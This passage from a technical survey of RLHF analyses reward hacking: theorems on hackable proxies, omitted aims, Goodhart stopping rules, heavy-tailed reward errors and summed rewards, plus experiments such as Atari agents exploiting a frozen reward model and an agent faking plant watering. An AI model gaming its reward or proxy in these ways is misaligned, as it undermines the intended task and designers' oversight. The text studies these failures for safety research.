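Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend a different kind of fixed penalty. They object that multiplier updates are unstable and guarantee the limit only on average over training, so the final policy may not meet it. Their objective charges only for the excess over the limit:

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

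The weight now only has to exceed a threshold. In the three-response example, any $\lambda$ above 1.51 gives exactly 5% harmful responses. At $\lambda = 3$, an ordinary penalty would reduce the share to about 0.3% and give up some reward, while this one keeps it at 5%. Doubling the rewards raises the threshold only to 2.64, so $\lambda = 3$ still gives 5%.

Pandit and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the best policy's excess cost below $\epsilon$. With rewards up to 2 and a tolerance of one percentage point, this gives a weight of 200, and weights this large can make training difficult. They instead use a moderate weight that they do not derive from the bound, so the guarantee does not cover the policies they train. They also disagree with Ramirez and colleagues less than it seems, because Ramirez and colleagues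 explicitly exempt penalties that apply only to violations, and both groups want the limit itself to appear in the objective.

With either method, meeting a limit on average does not guarantee meeting it on each prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are like the one in the example and half are like the one where the reference policy gives 20% harmful responses. A single multiplier of about 2.04 brings the overall share of harmful responses to 5%, but the share is about 2% on the first kind of prompt and 8% on the second.

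A limit also depends on the cost having a meaningful scale, as a collision rate does. A learned harm score may lack one, and a team that enforces a limit on it also enforces the mistakes of the model that produced it. Dai and colleagues train their cost model on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe and on comparisons of which response is more harmful, with the boundary set at zero. Pandit and colleagues point out that five responses yield five labels but ten comparisons, and that the comparisons can push a safe response over the boundary because the others are safer. In one example they report, a reply told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith, and the Safe RLHF cost model classed it as unsafe.

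## Why raising a proxy can lower what was intended

A team that finds the right multiplier for its limit, or the best policy for its weights, has still optimised only the proxy objective. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy objective while lowering the intended one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a recent survey (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), treats padded answers, flattery and tampering with tests as different ways of exploiting the same gap between what designers want and what they score. Several theorems describe when that gap does damage. Each assumes a different fault in the proxy, so each supports a different remedy.

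### Two policies that the scores rank in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and an intended reward hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{intended}}(\pi) > J_{\text{intended}}(\pi')$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score but does half as much useful work.

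In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) compared a proxy reward with a hidden score for the intended task in a text game about watering tomatoes, where an agent can gain reward by making the plants look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both, so the model with the higher reward did worse at the intended task. Neither model had trained on the game. When the researchers trained smaller models directly on the rewards of such games, the gap between the two scores widened.

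Rewarding the bedroom too repairs the cleaning robot's proxy if the robot must clean the same rooms every day, because the proxy and the owner's reward then never rank two plans in opposite orders. But if the robot may act at random, the rewards are hackable again. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the new proxy and 1 for the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on half of the days scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 for the owner. Switching from the second plan to the first therefore raises the proxy and lowers the owner's reward.

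Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. In any environment with finitely many situations and actions, if random policies are allowed, a proxy and an intended reward are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or they rank all policies identically. This is because both scores are linear in the occupation measure (how often a policy takes each action in each situation). Policies with equal proxy scores therefore form a flat surface, as do policies with equal intended scores. Unless the two surfaces are parallel, they cross at every policy in the interior, and the wedge between them contains nearby policies that are better on one score and worse on the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because the wedge fits inside any set of policies that has volume. Hacking can be avoided only by restricting the policies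 to a set without volume, such as a finite list.

In the combined objective, $r - \lambda C$ is a reward of this kind. It is hackable at every penalty weight $\lambda$, unless the weighted reward happens to rank every policy exactly as the designers would. The KL penalty and the imitation term are not rewards in this sense, because they depend on the policy's probabilities as well as its outputs. They can keep training close to a known policy, but even a small region around that policy contains wedges.

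This is a theorem about what could happen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that it also counts harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable because a policy that solved climate change would score badly on it, but nobody expects the robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

A narrower definition compares the end of training with its start. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count a case as reward hacking only if the policy that is best for the proxy earns less intended reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as $J_{\text{intended}}(\pi^{*}_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{intended}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the intended score starts at 5, climbs to 8 and ends at 6, the last part of training did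 harm and the two rewards are hackable. The narrower definition doesn't count this as reward hacking, because the final policy is still better than the one the team began with.

### Aims left out of the sum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that measures some aims correctly and omits the rest. The state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The optimiser is scored only on the attributes in the proxy.

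The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality. The starting point used here is invented, and none of the four can fall below zero.

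| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the middle, raising the proxy also raises what was intended, because revenue and engagement are scarce and giving up a little diversity gains a lot of both. After that, the proxy keeps rising, but the diversity lost is worth more than the revenue and engagement gained, so what was intended falls.

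The floors of zero limit the loss here. The second theorem covers lower floors. It assumes that the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is always compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation ends below it if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, whatever the optimisation algorithm. The loss depends on attributes competing for resources. If engagement could improve without reducing diversity, leaving diversity out of the proxy would do no harm.

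Adding a constraint cost is one way to restore an omitted aim. But each cost covers one aim, and the theorem still applies to any aim that is missing, such as avoiding a kind of harm outside the annotators' categories. A preference reward model omits whatever judges cannot see. If they read an answer without checking its facts, training can make answers more fluent but less accurate.

The imitation term and the KL penalty, by contrast, can protect aims that nobody has named. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy is safe if the system holds every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy values the other attributes correctly given those starting values. Staying close to good demonstrations only loosely approximates this condition, because closeness in probability does not keep any particular attribute fixed.

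Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, people include the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. When that ranking changes, they stop the optimisation or revise the proxy. In the table, that means stopping in the middle. The guarantee requires an optimiser that wastes nothing and acts slowly enough for its supervisors to keep up. If the system might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the safest plan in their model is to switch it off immediately.

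### When to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the same rise and fall with geometry. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats a policy's occupation measure as a point and a reward as an arrow, so the policy's score depends on how far its point lies in the direction of the arrow. The quality of a proxy is then the angle between its arrow and the intended one, ignoring any part of either that no policy can affect. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies alike.

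Suppose the proxy arrow points straight up, as $(0, 1)$, and the intended arrow is $(0.8, 0.6)$, 53 degrees away. Moving one unit up raises the proxy by 1 and the intended score by 0.6. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible and has to move along it. If the edge runs in the direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$, no available move raises both scores, and each further unit along the edge raises the proxy by 0.6 and lowers the intended score by 0.28.

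Their stopping rule uses the fact that proxy gains shrink as the policy runs into more edges. If $\theta$ is the largest angle that could separate the two rewards and $\mu_i$ is the occupation measure at step $i$, training should stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \mu_{i+1} - \mu_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

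The left side is the proxy gained per unit of movement. In the example, $\sin 53^\circ = 0.8$ and the proxy arrow has length 1, so training continues on the way up, where the gain is 1, and stops at the edge, where it falls to 0.6. If the gains per unit of movement do shrink steadily, this stopping point gives the best worst-case result on the path over all intended rewards within the angle. The rule is pessimistic, so it can stop too early. If the intended arrow had been $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which is also 53 degrees from the proxy, each unit along the edge would have raised the intended score by 1.0.

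Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds that they could solve exactly, such as grids and random decision problems. The intended score rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable bound on the angle, because if the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

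A wrong penalty weight also turns the proxy away from the intended objective, even when the reward and cost are both correct. For example, if reward and cost are arrows of equal length at right angles and the right penalty weight is 2, training with a weight of 1 puts the proxy about 18 degrees from the intended objective. An error in the preference reward model adds a separate angle. Demonstrations affect the angle only if they help to correct the reward, but a policy that starts from good demonstrations needs to change less to become useful, so a team can stop training sooner.

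### A proxy that is right only near the reference policy

Designers usually pick a proxy because it tracks their aim in behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the intended reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few autonomous cars among human drivers, where the aim is to reduce total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. After the policy was trained on average speed, the correlation no longer held and commutes were longer than before.

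Such a breakdown does not require a weak correlation. Suppose that half of the reference policy's responses are poor, almost all the rest are good, and one in a thousand is a strange text that the proxy overrates. Poor responses score 0 on both the proxy and the intended reward, and good ones score 1 on both. The strange text scores 2 on the proxy and −5 on the intended reward. Under the reference policy, the correlation between the two is 0.91. The closed formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives these results:

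| KL weight $\beta$ | Share of strange text | Average proxy reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 1.22 | −0.37 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | −4.87 |

Training with a moderate KL penalty gives a better policy than the reference, but weakening the penalty too much gives a far worse one. This decline does not show up in the proxy reward.

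Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for leaving the reference policy guarantees a minimum gain in intended reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Their theory favours a different measure of distance, the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the average over the reference policy's outputs of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$. A short calculation shows why it suits the problem. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let $\kappa$ be their correlation. The intended reward is then $\kappa$ times the proxy, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. Training might move towards outputs where the remainder is bad, but the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the loss:

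$$\text{intended gain} \;\ge\; \kappa \times \text{proxy gain} \;-\; \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

A policy might gain 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward at a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1. If the correlation between the proxy and the intended reward is 0.8, the intended reward rises by at least $0.72 - 0.60 = 0.12$. If the correlation is 0.6, the lower bound is −0.26, so the intended reward may fall.

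In the table, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the KL divergence from about 0.35 to 1.5 and the $\chi^2$ divergence from about 0.7 to 52. The $\chi^2$ divergence increases much more when a rare output becomes common, which is the danger here.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring distance between occupation measures instead of between action probabilities. This matters most for cars and robots, where slight but constant changes in steering can lead somewhere the reference policy never goes. When a language model writes a single response, the situation is the text so far, so a divergence over whole responses already accounts for it. In their tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, the $\chi^2$ version also tended to be less sensitive to the choice of weight than the KL version.

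The same reasoning applies to a learned constraint cost, which is accurate only on outputs like those its annotators labelled. A hand-written cost such as a collision count doesn't have this problem. An imitation term is of limited help because it changes only slightly when new outputs become common.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty can fail more completely when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of the error exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as we like. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, the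 true utility of these policies approaches a value no better than the reference policy's.

The construction moves a little probability onto extreme outputs. Suppose a reference output has an error above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy that puts 1% of its probability on outputs with errors above 1,000 raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about $0.01 \times \ln(0.01/10^{-9}) \approx 0.16$. Putting one part in 100,000 on errors above a million gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. Under a light tail of $e^{-t}$, each of these policies would have a KL divergence of about 10, because the reference would produce extreme outputs far less often. In the closed formula, a heavy tail makes the normalising sum $Z$ infinite for every $\beta$, so no best policy exists.

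The result is more encouraging when utility and error are independent and both have light tails. If utility also has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. This can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among middling responses. Selecting the highest proxy scores then selects middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and average utility ends up where it started.

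They also examined two open reward models and found rewards that looked light-tailed, even after a deliberate search for high-scoring text. Producing the best text from that search 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by about 13 units and the average reward by less than 0.03. Since over-optimisation still happens in practice, they suspect that the reward models' errors depend on the quality of the text. They also warn that a policy that gets its reward from occasional high-scoring text is only one of many that score well, so training may not find it.

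A bounded reward rules out this failure. Scores from a program that marks answers 0 or 1 have no tail, and neither does a collision indicator. A learned cost needs the same care as a learned reward, because a hugely negative cost, once multiplied by $-\lambda$, acts as a huge reward. If the real stakes are unbounded, however, a bounded score can hide differences between extreme outcomes. A trading system with clipped rewards, for example, has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

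The $\chi^2$ penalty stops the policies in the example because their divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million. It works only when the errors have finite variance. With a tail of $t^{-2}$, the variance is infinite and the divergence stays near 100 however extreme the outputs become. The imitation term offers almost no protection, because moving 1% of a policy's probability away from the demonstrated outputs raises the imitation loss by only about 0.01.

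### Two accurate rewards whose sum misleads

Every failure so far involves a proxy that omits something, mismeasures it or gives it the wrong weight. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on the sum of two rewards can sacrifice the more important one even when both measure what they should and count equally. The primary reward is for the main task, such as solving a mathematics problem correctly. The auxiliary reward is for an added property, such as keeping the answer under 200 tokens. Each reward is either 0 or 1.

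For a given prompt, the policy chooses among three actions. One earns nothing. The auxiliary-favouring action is like a quick guess, which is always short and occasionally right. The primary-favouring action is like working through the problem. Two probabilities describe the outcomes of the last two actions. The compatibility $q$, which is the same for both actions, is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The primary success rate $\rho$ is the chance that an attempt at the main task succeeds when it does not earn both.

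| Action | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-favouring | $q$ | $1-q$ | 0 | 0 |
| Primary-favouring | $q$ | 0 | $(1-q)\rho$ | $(1-q)(1-\rho)$ |

With $q = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, working through the problem gives a correct answer 91% of the time, and guessing gives one 10% of the time. But guessing has the higher average total, 1.10 against 1.01. The difference is $(1-q)(1-\rho)$, so guessing has the higher total whenever the main task is not certain to succeed.

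Their Theorem 1 extends this from averages to training. It applies to any combining rule that treats the rewards alike, never lowers the total when a reward is added, and gives a higher total for one reward than for none. If $q$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, then under the averaged updates of GRPO, the group-based algorithm described earlier, the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action tends to 1. This holds for any step size, any group of at least two responses and any starting policy that gives each action some probability, including one that nearly always works through the problem.

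The proof pairs the random rewards of the guess and the worked answer. With probability $q$, both earn both rewards. Otherwise the guess always earns one reward, and the worked answer earns one only with probability $\rho$. So in every pair, the guess earns at least as much as the worked answer, and sometimes more. GRPO's advantage never falls when a response's own reward rises and the rest of the group stays the same. The guess therefore has the highest average advantage, whatever the current policy. Advantages average to zero across the policy, so the guess has a positive average advantage and the useless action a negative one, and the useless action's probability goes to zero. Of the two remaining actions, the guess has a positive average advantage and the worked answer a negative one, so the guess's probability goes to one.

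The guess may not start to take over at once. An action's update also depends on how often the policy samples it, so a common worked answer can increase its share relative to a rare guess while both are replacing the useless action. Li and colleagues computed a case with $q = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, starting from 50% useless responses, 5% guesses and 45% worked answers. They assumed that the designers valued correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, which makes the worked answer worth 0.83 and the guess 0.19. The policy's value rose at first, so a team watching the early part of the run would have had no cause for concern. It then fell towards 0.19, with the guess reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates.

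Whether the outcome is reward hacking depends on what the designers want. If they valued brevity as much as correctness, guessing would be the right policy. The sum is a poor proxy because it gives equal credit to aims that the designers do not value equally.

#### Unequal weights

The natural response is to give the auxiliary reward less weight. Let the weights be $w_P$ for the primary reward and $w_A$ for the auxiliary one. Subtracting the two expected sums in their model gives

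$$\underbrace{(q\,w_P + w_A)}_{\text{auxiliary-favouring}} - \underbrace{\big([q+(1-q)\rho]\,w_P + q\,w_A\big)}_{\text{primary-favouring}} = (1-q)\,(w_A - \rho\, w_P)$$

The weighted sum therefore favours the auxiliary action when $w_A/w_P > \rho$, regardless of the compatibility. This threshold is calculated from the model, not measured. Li and colleagues report the same threshold for exact policy gradients and for a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

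Suppose the ratio is 0.3 and $q = 0.1$. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, the guess scores 0.40 and the worked answer 0.94, so the weight is safe. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.05, the guess still scores 0.40 but the worked answer scores only 0.175. The same weight then trains the policy to guess on hard problems, where it most needs practice, which is harmful if the designers care only about correctness. To be safe on every prompt, a single weight must be below the success rate on the hardest one.

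Standard GRPO makes this worse on hard prompts. If no response in a group solves the problem, the only rewards left are 0 and $w_A$, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny $w_A$ into a full-sized advantage. Li and colleagues computed the largest safe ratio for groups of eight with $q = 0$:

| Primary success rate | Threshold for the expected sum | GRPO, starting with 85% worked answers | GRPO, starting with 60% guesses |
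|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none |

At success rates of 0.2 or less, none of the ratios they tested was safe from either starting point, not even one in a thousand. They propose giving the auxiliary reward only when the response also earns the primary one. In the model, this leads to the worked answer whenever that answer has any chance of success and $q$ is below 1. The designers need not know in advance which reward is primary. The method first trains the policy briefly on each reward alone and prioritizes the one that changes it least, although a small change does not guarantee that the reward matches what the designers want.

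#### How far the model reaches

The model has one step, three actions and two yes-or-no rewards, and it replaces the random updates of real training with their average. Li and colleagues also saw correctness collapse in language models trained on summed rewards, but the theorem does not cover those runs. The theorem describes the limit as training continues forever, and getting close to that limit may take very many updates. With $\rho = 0.5$, $q = 0.8$ and guesses rare at the start, the policy took about a million updates to guess 99% of the time.

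The analysis also leaves out the KL penalty and the imitation term, either of which would change the result. In the equal-weight example, guessing scores 0.09 higher than working through the problem. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of guessing, relative to working through the problem, by $e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$, so it guesses more often but not always. Demonstrations of worked answers would counteract this shift for as long as the imitation term stayed in the loss.

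Using a single compatibility number requires the strong assumption that a response pursuing the main task earns the auxiliary reward only as often as a guess is right. Refusals do not fit this pattern. Suppose a refusal is always harmless and never helpful, while an attempt to help succeeds half the time and is harmless 95% of the time. The weighted sum then favours refusing only if harmlessness has more than ten times the weight of helpfulness, since $0.5/(1-0.95) = 10$. Equal weights would not favour refusing, so a team needs to estimate how often its own rewards occur together before it applies the threshold.

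## Experiments that add imitation to a learned preference reward

Most of the theorems above leave out the imitation term, so its practical effect has to be tested in experiments. Developers have variously hoped that it would limit reward hacking by keeping the policy near behaviour that people have approved, preserve skills the policy already has, or help exploration by providing examples of good behaviour that the policy would rarely produce by itself. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others, and the experiments support them very unevenly.

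### Nine Atari games

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. The agents learned from three to nine recorded episodes of an expert game tester playing each game, and from comparisons between pairs of 1.7-second clips of their own play. A reward model fitted to the comparisons supplied the reward. In most runs, a program compared the clips by which one earned more points, so the researchers could run many experiments and check the learned reward against the real one.

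Their agent learns a value $Q(o,a)$ for each action $a$ on each screen $o$. The value estimates future reward, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value. Training minimises

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{RL}}(Q) + w_E\,J_E(Q) + w_2\,J_{L2}(Q)$$

The first term makes the values consistent with the learned reward, and the last keeps the network's parameters small. The imitation term is $J_E$, with a fixed weight of $w_E = 1$. On a recorded screen where the expert took action $a_E$, it is

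$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(o,a) + m(a)\big] - Q(o,a_E)$$

where $m(a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. If the expert's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.6, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once the expert's action leads by a full point.

One point is large compared with the rewards, which have a standard deviation of 0.05, as mentioned earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, another action would have to bring rewards one standard deviation higher for about 22 steps to be worth one point more. The imitation term is therefore strong, but it applies only to the recorded screens.

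Ibarz and colleagues compared imitation alone, preferences alone and the two together. The runs with preferences used 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons over 50 million steps. In another set of runs, they also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips from the agent's early play with clips from the recordings and marking the recorded clip as better. The scores below come from runs with the most comparisons.

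| Game | Expert's average | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where points are hard to earn. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an unguided agent almost never scores, so most pairs of clips are ties and the judge's comparisons give the agent little to learn from. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. In Q*bert, an agent trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Across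 the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

Imitation hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played poorly and the agent could easily do better. The team tried to fix this by gradually removing the imitation term during training. This raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. No single schedule suited every game, because the right weight depended on whether the agent could play better than the expert.

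Adding preferences to imitation raised the score on every game except Private Eye (the paper's abstract counts seven improvements, not eight), and on six games the smallest number of comparisons was enough to raise it. In Private Eye, preferences made the agent much worse than imitation alone unless the team also used the automatic labels, which gave the reward model something to learn from when comparisons between the agent's own clips were nearly all ties. In Breakout, the automatic labels lowered the score because the expert never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

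### A frozen reward model

To test directly for reward hacking, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This gave no significant improvement on any game, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did far worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. The new agents' predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed, because they had found loopholes in the reward model.

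In the normal procedure, the agent played 100,000 steps, the judge compared clips from that play, and the reward model trained on the new comparisons. The team repeated this 500 times. When an agent began to exploit a loophole, the judge soon saw clips of the exploit and ranked them lower. Persistent reward hacking appeared only after the labelling had stopped.

The evidence suggests that this protection comes from the fresh labels rather than the demonstrations. When the researchers added errors to the comparisons, game scores sometimes dipped while the predicted reward rose, even though those agents had the imitation term and the recorded demonstrations. The scores recovered as labelling continued.

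Human judges introduced errors that the imitation term did not correct either. In Pong, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which do not lower the game score, and the agent became passive. Both agents had expert recordings to imitate, but these showed them what to do only on screens that the expert had seen. On other screens, a faulty reward could still determine their behaviour.

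### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

The imitation term in InstructGPT (2022) had another purpose. After Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on a preference reward, it did worse on several standard language tests. They called this an "alignment tax" and tried to remove it with the combined objective given earlier, without the constraint cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

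The weights were $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, not a demonstration. Training used eight pretraining examples per episode, which doubled the training time.

These scores are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension. For these two tests and the translation test, the prompt included a few worked examples before each question.

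| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Preference reward, no pretraining text | Preference reward with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| DROP, no worked examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |

The pretraining term recovered all of the performance lost on SQuAD and most of that lost on DROP and translation. It helped little on DROP without worked examples, where fine-tuning on demonstrations alone had already removed most of the score. Labellers liked the models about equally with and without the term.

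Ouyang and colleagues then varied the pretraining and KL weights on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A pretraining weight of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and a suitable weight reduced the learned reward only slightly. They settled on 27.8 because it worked for every model size. They also tried removing the pretraining term and raising the KL weight instead, with the original GPT-3 as the reference policy. Even a KL weight of 2.0, a hundred times the default, did not reverse the losses, and the learned reward dropped sharply.

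A likely reason is that training computes the KL penalty on the policy's answers to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts resemble a SQuAD passage with a question, so the penalty does little to preserve the policy's behaviour on such questions. The pretraining text covers a much wider range of material than the prompts do.

The pretraining term preserved skills but did not remove the need for a KL penalty. With the term in place, human ratings were best at a KL weight of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The poor ratings at 0 suggest that imitating ordinary text is not enough to stop over-optimisation of the reward model. The protection of old skills also wore off when the team trained for twice as long, with scores on SQuAD and DROP starting above GPT-3's level and ending slightly below it.

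Imitating pretraining text can also bring back the pretrained model's faults. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding the pretraining term lowered the share of true and informative answers from 75% to 69% in the largest model, and from 52% to 29% in the smallest. GPT-3 scored 25% at the largest size and 19% at the smallest. This pattern is consistent with the term pulling the policy back towards everything in the pretraining text, including its errors.

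### Imitation as a guard against reward-model errors

There is a theoretical case that an imitation term does limit over-optimisation, provided it imitates the right answers. The argument builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO reverses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Any policy $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

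$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss depends only on how far the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected answer falls faster, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

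Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Three answers a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. Any policy that never produces b minimises the DPO loss, including one that splits its probability evenly between a and c. That policy's average true reward is 0.5, lower than the reference policy's 0.675. Adding $-\log\pi_\theta(a)$ to the loss leaves only one minimiser, the policy that always produces a.

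They derive this extra term from a more general principle of caution. Many reward functions fit a finite set of comparisons almost equally well, so the policy should do well even under an unfavourable one. Let $\ell(r)$ be the loss of reward $r$ on the comparisons, and let $y_b$ be an answer from a baseline policy. The cautious policy solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_b)\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\ell(r)\Big\}$$

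An imaginary opponent picks the reward function $r$. Where the data contain little information about an answer, the opponent can lower that answer's reward without fitting the data much worse, so the policy gains nothing by favoring that answer.

Suppose we can swap the order and solve for the policy first. The highest achievable reward less the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z$, as shown earlier, so the part multiplied by $\eta$ becomes $\beta\log Z - r(x,y_b)$. Substituting the identity from the same proof, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$, cancels $\beta \log Z$ and leaves $-\beta\log\pi_r(y_b\mid x)$, plus a term that doesn't depend on $r$. The whole problem is then to minimise

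$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)\big]$$

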